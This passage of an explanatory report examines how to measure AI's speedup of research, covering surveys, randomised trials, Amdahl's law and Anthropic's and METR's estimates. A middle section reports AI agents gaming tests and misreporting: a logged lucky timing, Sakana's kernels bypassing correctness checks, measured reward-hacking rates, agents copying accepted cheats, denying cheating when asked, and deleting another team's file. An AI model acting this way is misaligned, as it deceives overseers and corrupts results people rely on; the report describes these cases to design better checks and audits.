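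Kwa's method doesn't require anyone to imagine a world without AI, but it assumes that people divide their time sensibly between coding and everything else. That assumption is less likely to hold if they code more because AI has made it fun.

### Corrections made after the results

If people overestimate their speedups, it seems reasonable to reduce survey figures before using them, but it is hard to decide by how much. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, provides an example. In late 2024 the forecasters asked AI researchers how much AI was speeding up progress in algorithms, and the median answer was 1.2x. Their website gave 1.05x for December 2024.

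The forecasters had several reasons for the lower number. They thought researchers tend to underestimate how much of their own productivity gain fails to turn into faster progress. At least two respondents seemed not to understand the difference between productivity and progress. The survey and the website also used slightly different baselines. The forecasters mostly relied on their own judgement for 1.05x and used the survey as a rough check.

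One reader pointed out that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after seeing the answers could hide an important signal. The reader asked whether the forecasters could find a question that needed no correction, or decide on the correction in advance.

This demand is reasonable because forecasters who choose a correction after seeing the results can make almost any survey match what they already believed. If the median had been 1.4x, they might have applied a larger correction and still published 1.05x, in which case the survey could never have shown that they were wrong. Writing down the correction rule beforehand lets the data contradict the forecast, though the rule may still be inaccurate.

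Specifying the type of rule is also important, because three simple rules that all turn 1.2x into 1.05x give very different results for larger answers.

| Rule | Reported 1.2x | Reported 2x | Reported 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.14 | 1.05x | 1.75x | 3.5x |
| Keep a quarter of the gain | 1.05x | 1.25x | 1.75x |
| Raise to the power 0.27 | 1.05x | 1.20x | 1.45x |

The reader described the correction as a 75% reduction in the gain, while one of the forecasters thought it should be an exponent. The choice makes no difference at 1.2x but matters a great deal at Anthropic's 4x, and a single pair of numbers can't show which rule is right.

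The *AI 2027* correction also combined two adjustments, one for people misjudging the effect of AI and one for the difference between a researcher's productivity and the pace of progress. A survey can separate them by asking only about people's own work and leaving the forecaster to convert their answers into a pace of progress.

### Better questions

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers as well as the people doing the work. Managers see what a team delivers and may have less reason to mistake being busy for being productive. But like the workers, they have to imagine what the team would have done without AI, and a manager who chose to buy the tools may want the tools to look good.

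Greenblatt would prioritize surveying people who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they don't represent the staff as a whole. This would reduce misunderstandings, but such people may share a theory about how fast AI is improving. A company could survey a random sample and report the informed group's answers separately.

METR's review also recommends some simple changes: neutral wording, larger samples and answers on a scale from 0 to 100%. If a company follows up on some answers, it should choose them at random instead of picking only the surprising ones. METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare their predictions for 2027 with what they report that year.

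METR also suggests turning the question about giving up AI into a real offer. If some respondents actually lost their tools for a month in return for the sum they named, they would have a reason to name it carefully. The researchers could then ask the employer the same question, since the employer gets most of the benefit.

### Calibration on a measured subsample

The best way to correct self-reports is to measure the true speedup for some of the people who gave them. Suppose a company surveys 400 staff and picks 40 at random for a trial. Each lists some upcoming tasks and estimates how much AI would speed up each one, and then a coin flip determines whether they do that task with AI. The 40 report an average speedup of 3x, but their measured speedup is 1.5x.

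The simplest correction is to halve every answer. But this would turn a reported speedup of 1.5x into a slowdown, which may be wrong. With enough data, the company can fit a curve instead:

measured speedup = a × (reported speedup)^b

If people who report 2x turn out to be 1.3 times as fast, and those who report 4x are 1.6 times as fast, then b is 0.3 and a is about 1.06. Each doubling of the reported speedup goes with a measured speedup about 23% higher, so people who report 8x would be about twice as fast. If b were close to zero, you could not tell from the reports who benefits most from AI.

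A sample of forty people is enough to usefully correct the average. If about two-thirds of the individual measurements fall within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 17% either way. The exponent is harder to estimate because it depends on differences between people.

This only works if the people in the trial resemble the others, which may not be true if some refuse to work without AI, as in METR's second trial. Suppose AI makes 10 of the 40 people 3x as fast and the other 30 only 1.2x as fast, and those 10 refuse to take part. The true average is still 1.5x, but the trial measures 1.2x. The company would then divide everyone's answers by 2.5 instead of 2, which overcorrects.

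A company could estimate time savings from transcripts of people's coding sessions, as METR did with its own staff. The transcripts can include people who refuse, so the company could check whether those people seem to gain more than the others. But the transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to do with AI, so the company can't use them to correct for Cadillac tasks.

Correcting Anthropic's 4x figure with the error from METR's early-2025 trial gives different results depending on whether the error is treated as a ratio or as a difference in minutes. The developers in the trial estimated a 20% saving but took 19% longer, so their tasks took 1.19 ÷ 0.80, or 1.49 times as long as they thought. Anthropic's 4x means that 100 minutes of work takes 25 minutes with AI. Multiplying 25 by 1.49 gives 37 minutes, a speedup of 2.7x. Treated as a difference, the developers' error was 39 minutes for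 every 100 minutes of work. Adding 39 to 25 gives 64 minutes, a speedup of 1.6x.

Neither figure is reliable, because much has changed since that trial. Many people now hand whole tasks to agents instead of working alongside an AI assistant. The developers had also listed their tasks in advance, so their error did not include the effect of taking on Cadillac tasks, which would make the old correction too small for a modern survey. But many people now know about the trial and may already lower their estimates, as METR's staff seem to have done, so correcting their answers again would count the same error twice.

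A company would therefore need a new subsample whenever its tools change substantially. Trials that compare two AI models, such as METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, could make this easier because nobody has to work without AI. If participants used both models on different tasks and estimated how much faster the newer one had made them, researchers could compare the estimates with the measured difference. This would show whether people's judgement of AI tools is getting better or worse, though not how well they judge the gain over working without AI.

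## Speedups reported by AI systems about their own work

An AI agent that has optimised some code may report how much faster the code now runs, and anyone who has the code can time it again. A model may also read the record of a conversation or coding session and estimate how much time AI saved the person involved. These estimates are much harder to check, because nobody can watch the same person do the same work without AI.

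### A lucky timing logged as a record

In one well-documented case of a misleading report, Claude Mythos Preview reran identical code and made a user's program look 1.4% faster than it was. According to Anthropic, the model gave most of its about 160 extra experiments names such as "grind2" and "finalgrind". When its best time was 7.521 microseconds, it decided to run the code once more "to try for a new record". It eventually logged 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", although it had recorded a stable median of about 7.58 in its notes.

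An error of 1.4% hardly matters for a large speedup, but it can badly distort a small one. If the program took 7.80 microseconds before the model started, the true gain is 2.9%, but the lucky run shows a gain of 4.4%, about 1.5 times as much.

The model described this in its notes as "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement", but someone who saw only the list of records would not have known that the time was a fluke.

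### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

Faulty tests can cause much larger errors than lucky timings. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company compared its kernels with PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

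The company's own paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported a far more modest median speedup of 1.52x on 186 tasks. That figure excludes the 64 other tasks the system attempted, where it failed to match PyTorch. Across all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34x.

The results also depended on the baseline. PyTorch includes a compiler that can optimise code automatically. On the largest tasks, which were complete neural networks, the median AI-written kernel ran at 0.92 times the speed of compiled code. On simpler tasks, the kernels did better against compiled code than against ordinary PyTorch.

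Outsiders tried to verify the speedups and failed. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user looked through some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in how the test program handled memory. In some cases this let a kernel avoid the correctness check, so code that didn't do the work could pass as extremely fast.

Sakana admitted the problem within days. Its chief executive, David Ha, said early results from a corrected test put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1x to 2x, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

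*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports a test of an updated system on 200 of the original tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but only 1.49x without the tasks that had loopholes. Some of the false speedups were between 50x and 120x.

METR had earlier found problems in about 40 of the full set of 250 tasks. In some, the original code was needlessly slow. In others, the correct output hardly changed from one test to the next, which made it easy to fake. If 40 of the 200 tasks in the new experiment were faulty, their average speedup must have been nearly 10x to raise the overall average from 1.49x to 3.13x.

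A single false 100x speedup among 250 tasks raises the ordinary average by about 0.4x but barely changes the median. The median is therefore safer when a few results may be false, though it doesn't help if false results are common.

| Claim | Speedup |
|---|---|
| February announcement | 10x to 100x |
| February paper, median of the 186 successful tasks | 1.52x |
| February paper, median of all 250 tasks | 1.34x |
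| Ha's estimate after the correction | 1.1x to 2x |
| September, average of 200 tasks | 3.13x |
| September, average without the faulty tasks | 1.49x |

The September figures come from a newer system, so we can't tell from them how much of the February results was real. Sakana also built harder tests that run each kernel on several kinds of input. The best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's versions, so the system could produce large speedups on some operations without cheating.

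### How often agents cheat or misreport

Sakana's system used models that are now far out of date, but newer models still make false reports, some of which are simple mistakes. In one session, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had finished and had processed "100% of target tokens". After the user doubted this, the model checked again and found that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. A mistake like this can easily create a false speedup. If a run that is only 80% complete is mistaken for a finished one, it looks 1.25 times as fast as it is.

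Models also overstate what they have done. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 exaggerated how complete its work was, often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and failed to verify important claims. It also found the model less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Anthropic drew its examples of exaggeration from cases where the model had fallen short of a skilled researcher, so they don't show how common the problem is.

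Better figures exist for deliberate shortcuts. *Reward hacking* is when a system gets a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within a week of each other, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, respectively. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

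A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A single scenario may therefore account for a difference of a few percentage points, but not for the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers much more than reporting a false speedup. It includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

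Cheating also depends heavily on circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see each other's submissions. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

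False results are a particular problem for large automated searches. If agents build on a shared record, hundreds of them may copy the trick that produced one false result, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. If the agents worked separately, that result would be one error in the data.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

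Testers therefore have other AI models read the records of what each agent did, but these monitors make mistakes too. The US standards agency NIST had people check each case its monitor flagged as successful cheating. This removes false alarms but doesn't reveal the cases the monitor missed. To estimate how many cases its own monitor misses, the AI Security Institute ran it on examples of cheating that people had already identified.

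Suppose a monitor catches 24 of 30 known cheats, or 80%, and then finds 40 in a new set of runs. The true number is probably about 50. It could be higher, since the known cheats may have been easy for people to spot. The institute treats its own rates as lower bounds for this reason.

### From a cheating rate to the share of true reports

Most reported breakthroughs can be false even when few attempts lead to a false report, because real breakthroughs are also rare. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts to speed up a program. In 20 attempts, they find and report a real, large speedup, and in another 40, they report a large speedup that isn't real. Only 4% of the attempts led to a false report, but 40 of the 60 reports, or two-thirds, are false.

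Now suppose a check catches 90% of the false reports and lets all the true ones through. Four false reports remain alongside the 20 true ones, so 83% of the surviving reports are true. If the check also wrongly rejected two of the true ones, the share would still be 82%. In general,

share of reports that are true = T ÷ (T + F × (1 − c))

where T is the number of true reports, F is the number of false ones and c is the fraction of false reports that the check catches.

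The next table puts Gray Swan's rates into the formula. It assumes that 20 of 1,000 runs find a real speedup and that every cheating run reports a false one. The table is an illustration, because Gray Swan didn't test the models on speeding up programs.

| Runs with a false report | True reports, unchecked | True reports, after a 90% check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 71% | 96% |
| 8.0% | 20% | 71% |
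| 18.6% | 10% | 52% |
| 62.8% | 3% | 24% |

The same check can thus be adequate for one model and nearly useless for another. It also becomes less adequate as the claims become more extraordinary. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a real 100x speedup and 40 in 1,000 report a false one, four false reports pass the check along with the true one, so only 20% of the reports that pass are true.

A second check helps a great deal if it catches errors that the first one misses. If it removes 90% of the four false reports left in the original example, about 98% of the remaining reports are true. But a second check doesn't help if it misses the same errors as the first. Sakana, for example, could have rerun its kernels a hundred times on the flawed test program and got the same false speedups every time.

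### Estimates of the time saved

A model's estimates of how much time it saved people have a different set of problems. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, had Claude analyse 100,000 of its conversations with people. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that it had cut the time by about 80%. Cutting a 90-minute task by 80% leaves 18 minutes, a task speedup of 5x.

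Tamkin and McCrory tested whether Claude's judgements were reasonable. They reworded the instructions and got similar estimates. They also had Claude estimate the length of software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual times. Claude's estimates tracked those times slightly less well than the developers' own predictions did.

This result is useful, but it only weakly supports the 80% figure. Estimates can correlate well with the true times and still be much too high. If three tasks take 1, 2 and 4 hours and a model estimates 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect, yet any speedup calculated from those estimates will be twice as large as it should be. The test also covered only software tasks and only estimates of the time without AI. For the 80% figure, Claude also had to estimate the time with AI, from the conversation alone.

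A conversation also doesn't show how long the person spent afterwards checking Claude's answer, correcting it or fitting it into a larger project. Anthropic classed 52% of Claude conversations in November 2025 as "augmented", meaning that the person worked on the task with Claude instead of handing it over. In those conversations, much of the human effort may have happened between messages or after the last one.

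The next table applies three hypothetical changes to Claude's averages, first separately and then together. The failure row assumes the person notices the failure and then does the whole task by hand.

| Assumption | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates are right | 90 | 18 | 5x |
| The person also spends 20 minutes checking | 90 | 38 | 2.4x |
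| The task would really have taken half as long by hand | 45 | 18 | 2.5x |
| A third of Claude's attempts fail | 90 | 48 | 1.9x |
| All three | 45 | 53 | 0.85x |

None of these changes is extreme, but together they turn a fivefold speedup into a slowdown. We can therefore learn little from the 5x figure unless someone measures the missing quantities, though this doesn't show that Claude slows people down.

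Anthropic first calculated that gains of this size could add up to 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. It called this an upper bound that depended on adoption and on time spent checking the output, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic later tried to account for failures by having Claude judge whether it had succeeded in a million conversations and a million transcripts from software that uses Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that complex tasks brought larger time savings but also more failures. Counting the failures cut the estimated productivity gain roughly in half.

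The correction also relies on self-reports, because Claude did the judging. A model that exaggerates how complete its work is may also count some of its failures as successes. If so, the forecast should fall further.

METR used a similar method to estimate speedups of up to 13x from its staff's coding transcripts, yet those staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in METR's survey. Both results can be right, because the transcripts include "Cadillac tasks", which would take a long time by hand but are worth little.

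Transcripts may also mislead the model that reads them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote considerably more lines of code per task when they used AI. A model that judges a task by the amount of code produced would overestimate how long the work would have taken a person.

Randomised trials offer a better way to test such estimates, because they include tasks that people did without AI. Researchers could give a model the finished work from those tasks, hide the recorded times and ask it how long each task took. If the model's estimates averaged 1.5 times the recorded times, they could divide its other estimates by 1.5. This correction would be most reliable for work similar to the tasks in the trial. It would not help with Cadillac tasks, since a trial would contain few of them.

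### Checking a reported speedup

Much better checks are available for code. A sensible first check is whether the claimed speed is physically possible, which takes a few minutes. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an improved version of the test that Sakana used, includes guidance on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. For example, if a program has to read 6 billion bytes from a chip's memory, and the chip can read 3 trillion bytes per second, the program needs at least 2 milliseconds, so a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong.

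The next step is an *independent rerun*, in which someone other than the agent copies the code to a machine the agent has never used and times it with a test program the agent couldn't change. That person should also read the code. Scaling Intelligence Lab found models that wrote a new kernel but never used it, and others that called an existing library instead of writing a kernel. Calling a library may make the program faster, but that speedup isn't evidence that the model can write fast kernels.

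The program must also give correct answers on *inputs the agent hasn't seen*. The original KernelBench tested each program on only one configuration of inputs, so a program that worked only for that configuration could pass. If a faulty program gives the right answer on 95% of possible inputs, one random test has a 5% chance of exposing it, and 60 tests raise that chance to 95%. The inputs should vary in size as well as content, because a program may fail only on sizes the agent never tried.

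AI models can do some of this checking, but they shouldn't make the final judgment. Lange and colleagues at Sakana tuned three AI checkers to spot different kinds of faulty kernel. They were right 73% to 82% of the time, but these rates are rough because each checker was tuned on only 30 kernels. Sakana used the checkers to decide which kernels to test on a real chip, and an error at that stage does less harm than one in a final verdict.

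Timing comparisons need a fixed number of runs. For example, a tester could run the old and new programs twenty times each, alternating between them on the same machine, and compare the medians. Mythos Preview's lucky time would have made no difference under this rule. Comparing the fastest runs is also reasonable if both programs get the same number of attempts. The error comes from timing the new program 160 times and the old one only a few, which gives the new one more chances of an unusually fast run.

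The machine should automatically log every attempt, because an agent's own report may leave things out. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its repeated training runs.

Vaid's results are a reason not to let the other agents read that log. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). Auditors need to see every attempt, but a shared workspace should contain only results that have passed the checks. A company that finds a cheat should remove it from that workspace rather than just mark it as rejected.

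Finally, there should be a random audit that covers ordinary results as well as striking ones. For Mythos Preview's tests, Anthropic had software check every attempt for cheating and had people review the attempts with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to protect a claim about the best score, but one of the published results was an average, a 51.91x speedup in training a small language model. False results in the middle of the range can inflate an average too, and people reviewing the highest scores would miss a cheat that turns a failed attempt into a typical-looking success.

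Suppose agents report 1,000 results and a company can check only 80. It could check the 20 largest, where a false report would do the most harm, and pick the other 60 at random from the remaining 980. If 6 of the 60 are false, the best estimate is that 10% of those 980 are false, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 20%. If none of the 60 are false, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

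The company can use the results to correct its average. If all reported speedups average 1.2x, and the false tenth of them have a reported average of 1.5x but a true average of 1.0x, the corrected average is 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.15x.

The random sample should also include attempts that the agent reported as failures, so that the company can estimate how many real speedups its agents missed as well as how many false ones they reported.

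## From faster individuals to faster AI progress

Even when the speedup AI gives researchers is measured correctly, AI progress speeds up by less, because some of a company's work stays as slow as before and faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. In autumn 2026 METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, while Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times faster. Whether the two figures are consistent depends on how much progress speeds up when researchers do, and estimates of that differ widely.

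### Where the speedup gets lost

When one part of a process gets faster, the other parts increasingly set the pace. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (f ÷ s + 1 − f)

Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Bottlenecks can also move. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

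Limits on computing power are harder to get around. Suppose a team has enough chips to run 20 experiments a week, and its researchers can prepare 10 a week without AI. If AI makes them four times as fast, they can prepare 40, but the chips can still run only 20, so the team runs twice as many experiments as before.

The team can do somewhat better than that by running the most promising 20 of the 40, or by redesigning experiments so that each needs less chip time. In TasteVal, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half as much chip time as the best human expert to reach the same score. The loss therefore depends on how well extra thought can replace extra chips.

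### The conversion exponent

Forecasters often describe this trade-off with the formula

software progress = (researcher uplift)^a × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − a)

Software progress here means the pace at which researchers find better algorithms and training methods, as a multiple of the pace without AI. If computing power stays fixed, the second factor is 1 and

software progress = (researcher uplift)^a

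An exponent of 1 would mean that software progress speeds up as much as individual researchers do, and an exponent of 0 would mean that faster researchers make no difference. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the exponent at about 0.55. At that value, a 4x uplift makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

Models also improve because companies use more computing power to train them, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. This gives

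progress multiplier = ⅔ × (researcher uplift)^a + ⅓

so a 4x uplift makes overall progress about 1.75x as fast. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice matters a great deal.

| Exponent | Software progress at 4x uplift | Progress multiplier at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
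| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

The formula requires uplift to be equivalent to everyone doing all of their work faster. Hiring four times as many people speeds up research much less than making the same people four times as fast, because larger teams have to divide up and coordinate the work. AI agents that act like extra colleagues therefore provide less than proportional uplift.

### Anthropic's lower estimate

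In April, Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe." It had observed a 4x uplift among its staff, so doubling progress would take about 40x. If progress scales with the uplift raised to a power a, then 40^a = 2 and a is about 0.19. With that exponent, a 4x uplift speeds up progress by only about 1.3x.

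The 0.19 isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 0.55, because it is for overall progress and the 0.55 is for software alone. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, doubling overall progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, and the exponent becomes log 2.5 ÷ log 40, or about 0.25. That is still a little below the range Greenblatt finds plausible.

It is reasonable to think the exponent is low. Results from small models often fail to carry over to large ones, so researchers can't always replace one large experiment with several small ones. According to Anthropic, AI also helped mainly with engineering and not with research judgement. Faster engineering leaves more experiments waiting for chips, and researchers would need better judgement to choose well among them.

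Greenblatt thinks a 40x uplift would much more than double the pace of AI progress. A researcher working 40 times as fast would have the equivalent of 40 days to plan and analyse each day's experiments. They could look for cheaper versions of every test and stop failing ones early. Greenblatt has asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

Both estimates could be partly right, because a single exponent may not fit small and large uplifts equally well. Amdahl's law gives another curve, for a process in which only part of the work speeds up. For example, 55% of the research process might speed up with the researchers while the other 45% is limited by chips.

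| Researcher uplift | Exponent of 0.55 | Exponent of 0.19 | Amdahl's law, 55% sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.08x | 1.22x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 2.0x | 2.2x |

The last column starts close to Greenblatt's estimate and ends close to Anthropic's. So even if Anthropic was right that a 40x uplift would only double the pace of progress, a 4x uplift might already speed it up 1.7x. Greenblatt intended the 0.55 only for uplifts below about 30x.

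Anthropic's 4x may also have been too high. If the true uplift in April was 1.55x, as Greenblatt guessed, a tenfold increase would bring it to 15.5x, which raises the implied exponent for overall progress from 0.19 to 0.25. Neither exponent comes from an experiment, so a forecast that depends on one should also show the result for the other.

### What eight times as much code implies

The formula also needs a figure for uplift. Kwa infers an uplift above 2x from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code per person. This is one of the few estimates that doesn't rely on people's impressions.

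Kwa's simplest formula for uplift raises the growth in code to the power β, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With AI, each hour of coding produces more code, but each extra line is worth less because researchers already have so much. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding and do the same amount of other work. Only the amount of code changes, and an eightfold increase gives an uplift of 8^β.

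Kwa gets 2.83x by setting β to one half, which was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, but is substantially uncertain about that value. The uplift is above 2x only if β is more than one third, since the cube root of 8 is 2. For researchers who spent only 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be 1.87x.

Kwa also considered cases where the two effects don't cancel. They depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, then

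uplift = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

growth in code output = g^σ ÷ uplift^(σ − 1)

Kwa set the growth in code output to 8 and β to one half, and solved for the uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
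| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, people move time away from coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free many hours for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a coding speedup of about 4x is enough. The uplift is similar in both cases. Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely still spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

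This stability is partly a coincidence, because the differences cancel best when code output grows about 7.4-fold. If the real growth were 4.4-fold, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 would lower the uplift from about 2.2x to 2.0x. That range is still narrow, but its lower end is right at the 2x mark.

The most serious objections concern the code itself. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long, as METR's early-2025 trial suggested, the real growth is only 4.4-fold. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the next quarter. Kwa replies that longer code probably doesn't explain the growth after late 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then and the newer models don't seem much wordier. Even if the entire rise to 2.5 came from longer code, the remaining growth would be 3.2-fold, for an uplift of 1.8x. But Kwa acknowledges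 that people who no longer have time to read their code may let it get longer still.

Some of the code may be for barely useful Cadillac tasks, but Kwa argues that it can't be worthless. If AI makes it 25 times faster to write and people still choose to write it, it should be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as ordinary code that takes equally long to write by hand. If half of the new output were worth that little, useful output would be 4 + 4 × 0.04 = 4.16 times the old level, and the uplift would be 2.04x. If the code is also wordy, the uplift could easily be below 2x.

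The 4% figure does not hold as a lower bound if people code more for fun or because the company encourages it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as coding gets faster, unlike wordiness, which is closer to a fixed factor.

Kwa finds two other objections unlikely. One is that AI enormously speeds up only a small amount of unimportant code. The other is that the count of contributors has changed. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so if occasional contributors had stopped, the average per contributor would rise without anyone working faster.

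The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

An uplift above 2x is consistent with Anthropic's statement that overall progress had not doubled. With Greenblatt's exponent, an uplift of 2.83x makes software progress 1.77x as fast. Including the growth of training runs lowers the multiplier on overall progress to about 1.5x.

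Kwa warns against taking much comfort from this, because the multiplier leaves out growth in computing power. If Anthropic had eight times as many chips in two years and an uplift of 3.5x, its effective research effort would be about 5.1 times as large, although AI would account for only a factor of 2 in that increase. Researchers would need some of that effort to find harder improvements, because they would already have made the easy ones.

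### Anthropic's capability trend

A company can also measure the pace of progress directly and then ask how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic does this with its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its April estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.86x to 4.3x, depending on where it split the timeline.

An invented example shows why the split matters. A company's models score 100 points at first, 110 after 12 months, 115 after 18 months and 117.5 after 21 months, a steady gain of 10 points a year. After 24 months, a new model scores 126, six points above the trend.

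| Start of the "recent" period | Recent pace | Ratio to the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 16 points a year | 1.6 |
| Month 18 | 22 points a year | 2.2 |
| Month 21 | 34 points a year | 3.4 |

All three ratios come from the same jump of six points. A later split spreads that jump over a shorter period. Someone who picks the split after seeing the data can get almost any ratio in this range. One model above the trend is also not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change.

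Anthropic didn't credit AI with the acceleration, mainly because interviews traced the gains to human research. But knowing who had an idea doesn't show whether AI made the gain come sooner. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said that people come up with the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before.

Suppose a researcher has twelve ideas, one of which works. Testing each takes a week by hand and a day with AI. On average, the researcher finds the one that works after six and a half weeks by hand or six and a half working days with AI. Everyone interviewed about the gain would rightly credit the researcher, even though AI brought it forward by about five weeks.

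Anthropic also argued that any AI contribution must have come from earlier models, so "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing." Greenblatt calls this backward. If weaker models had already sped up research that much, the new one should speed it up more.

The company's follow-up on staff claims about Mythos Preview has a related weakness, because it could only lower the estimate of AI's role. Suppose staff report 10 major AI contributions and only 2 hold up, while AI also supplied the key step in 10 of 200 improvements that staff credited to people. The true total is 12, but the follow-up finds only 2. Checking a random 60 of the 200 would find about 3 of the 10 missed contributions, enough to show that the total of 2 was too low.

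### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August, Anthropic still put the speedup below 2x, but Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to *saturate*. A test saturates when models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had a model more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it.

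According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought in the private version of the report that its central estimate of just below 2 was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Small differences like this matter only because the company's policy has a threshold at 2. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

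In September, Anthropic began publishing a different kind of measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the first figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D.

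A share of work is hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% took no human time and the other 74% went no faster, people would finish all the work in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35x. The speedup could be much higher if AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower if much of the 26% is work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

### METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best outside evidence on this question. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work on it from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. The data included test scores for unreleased models, details of training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

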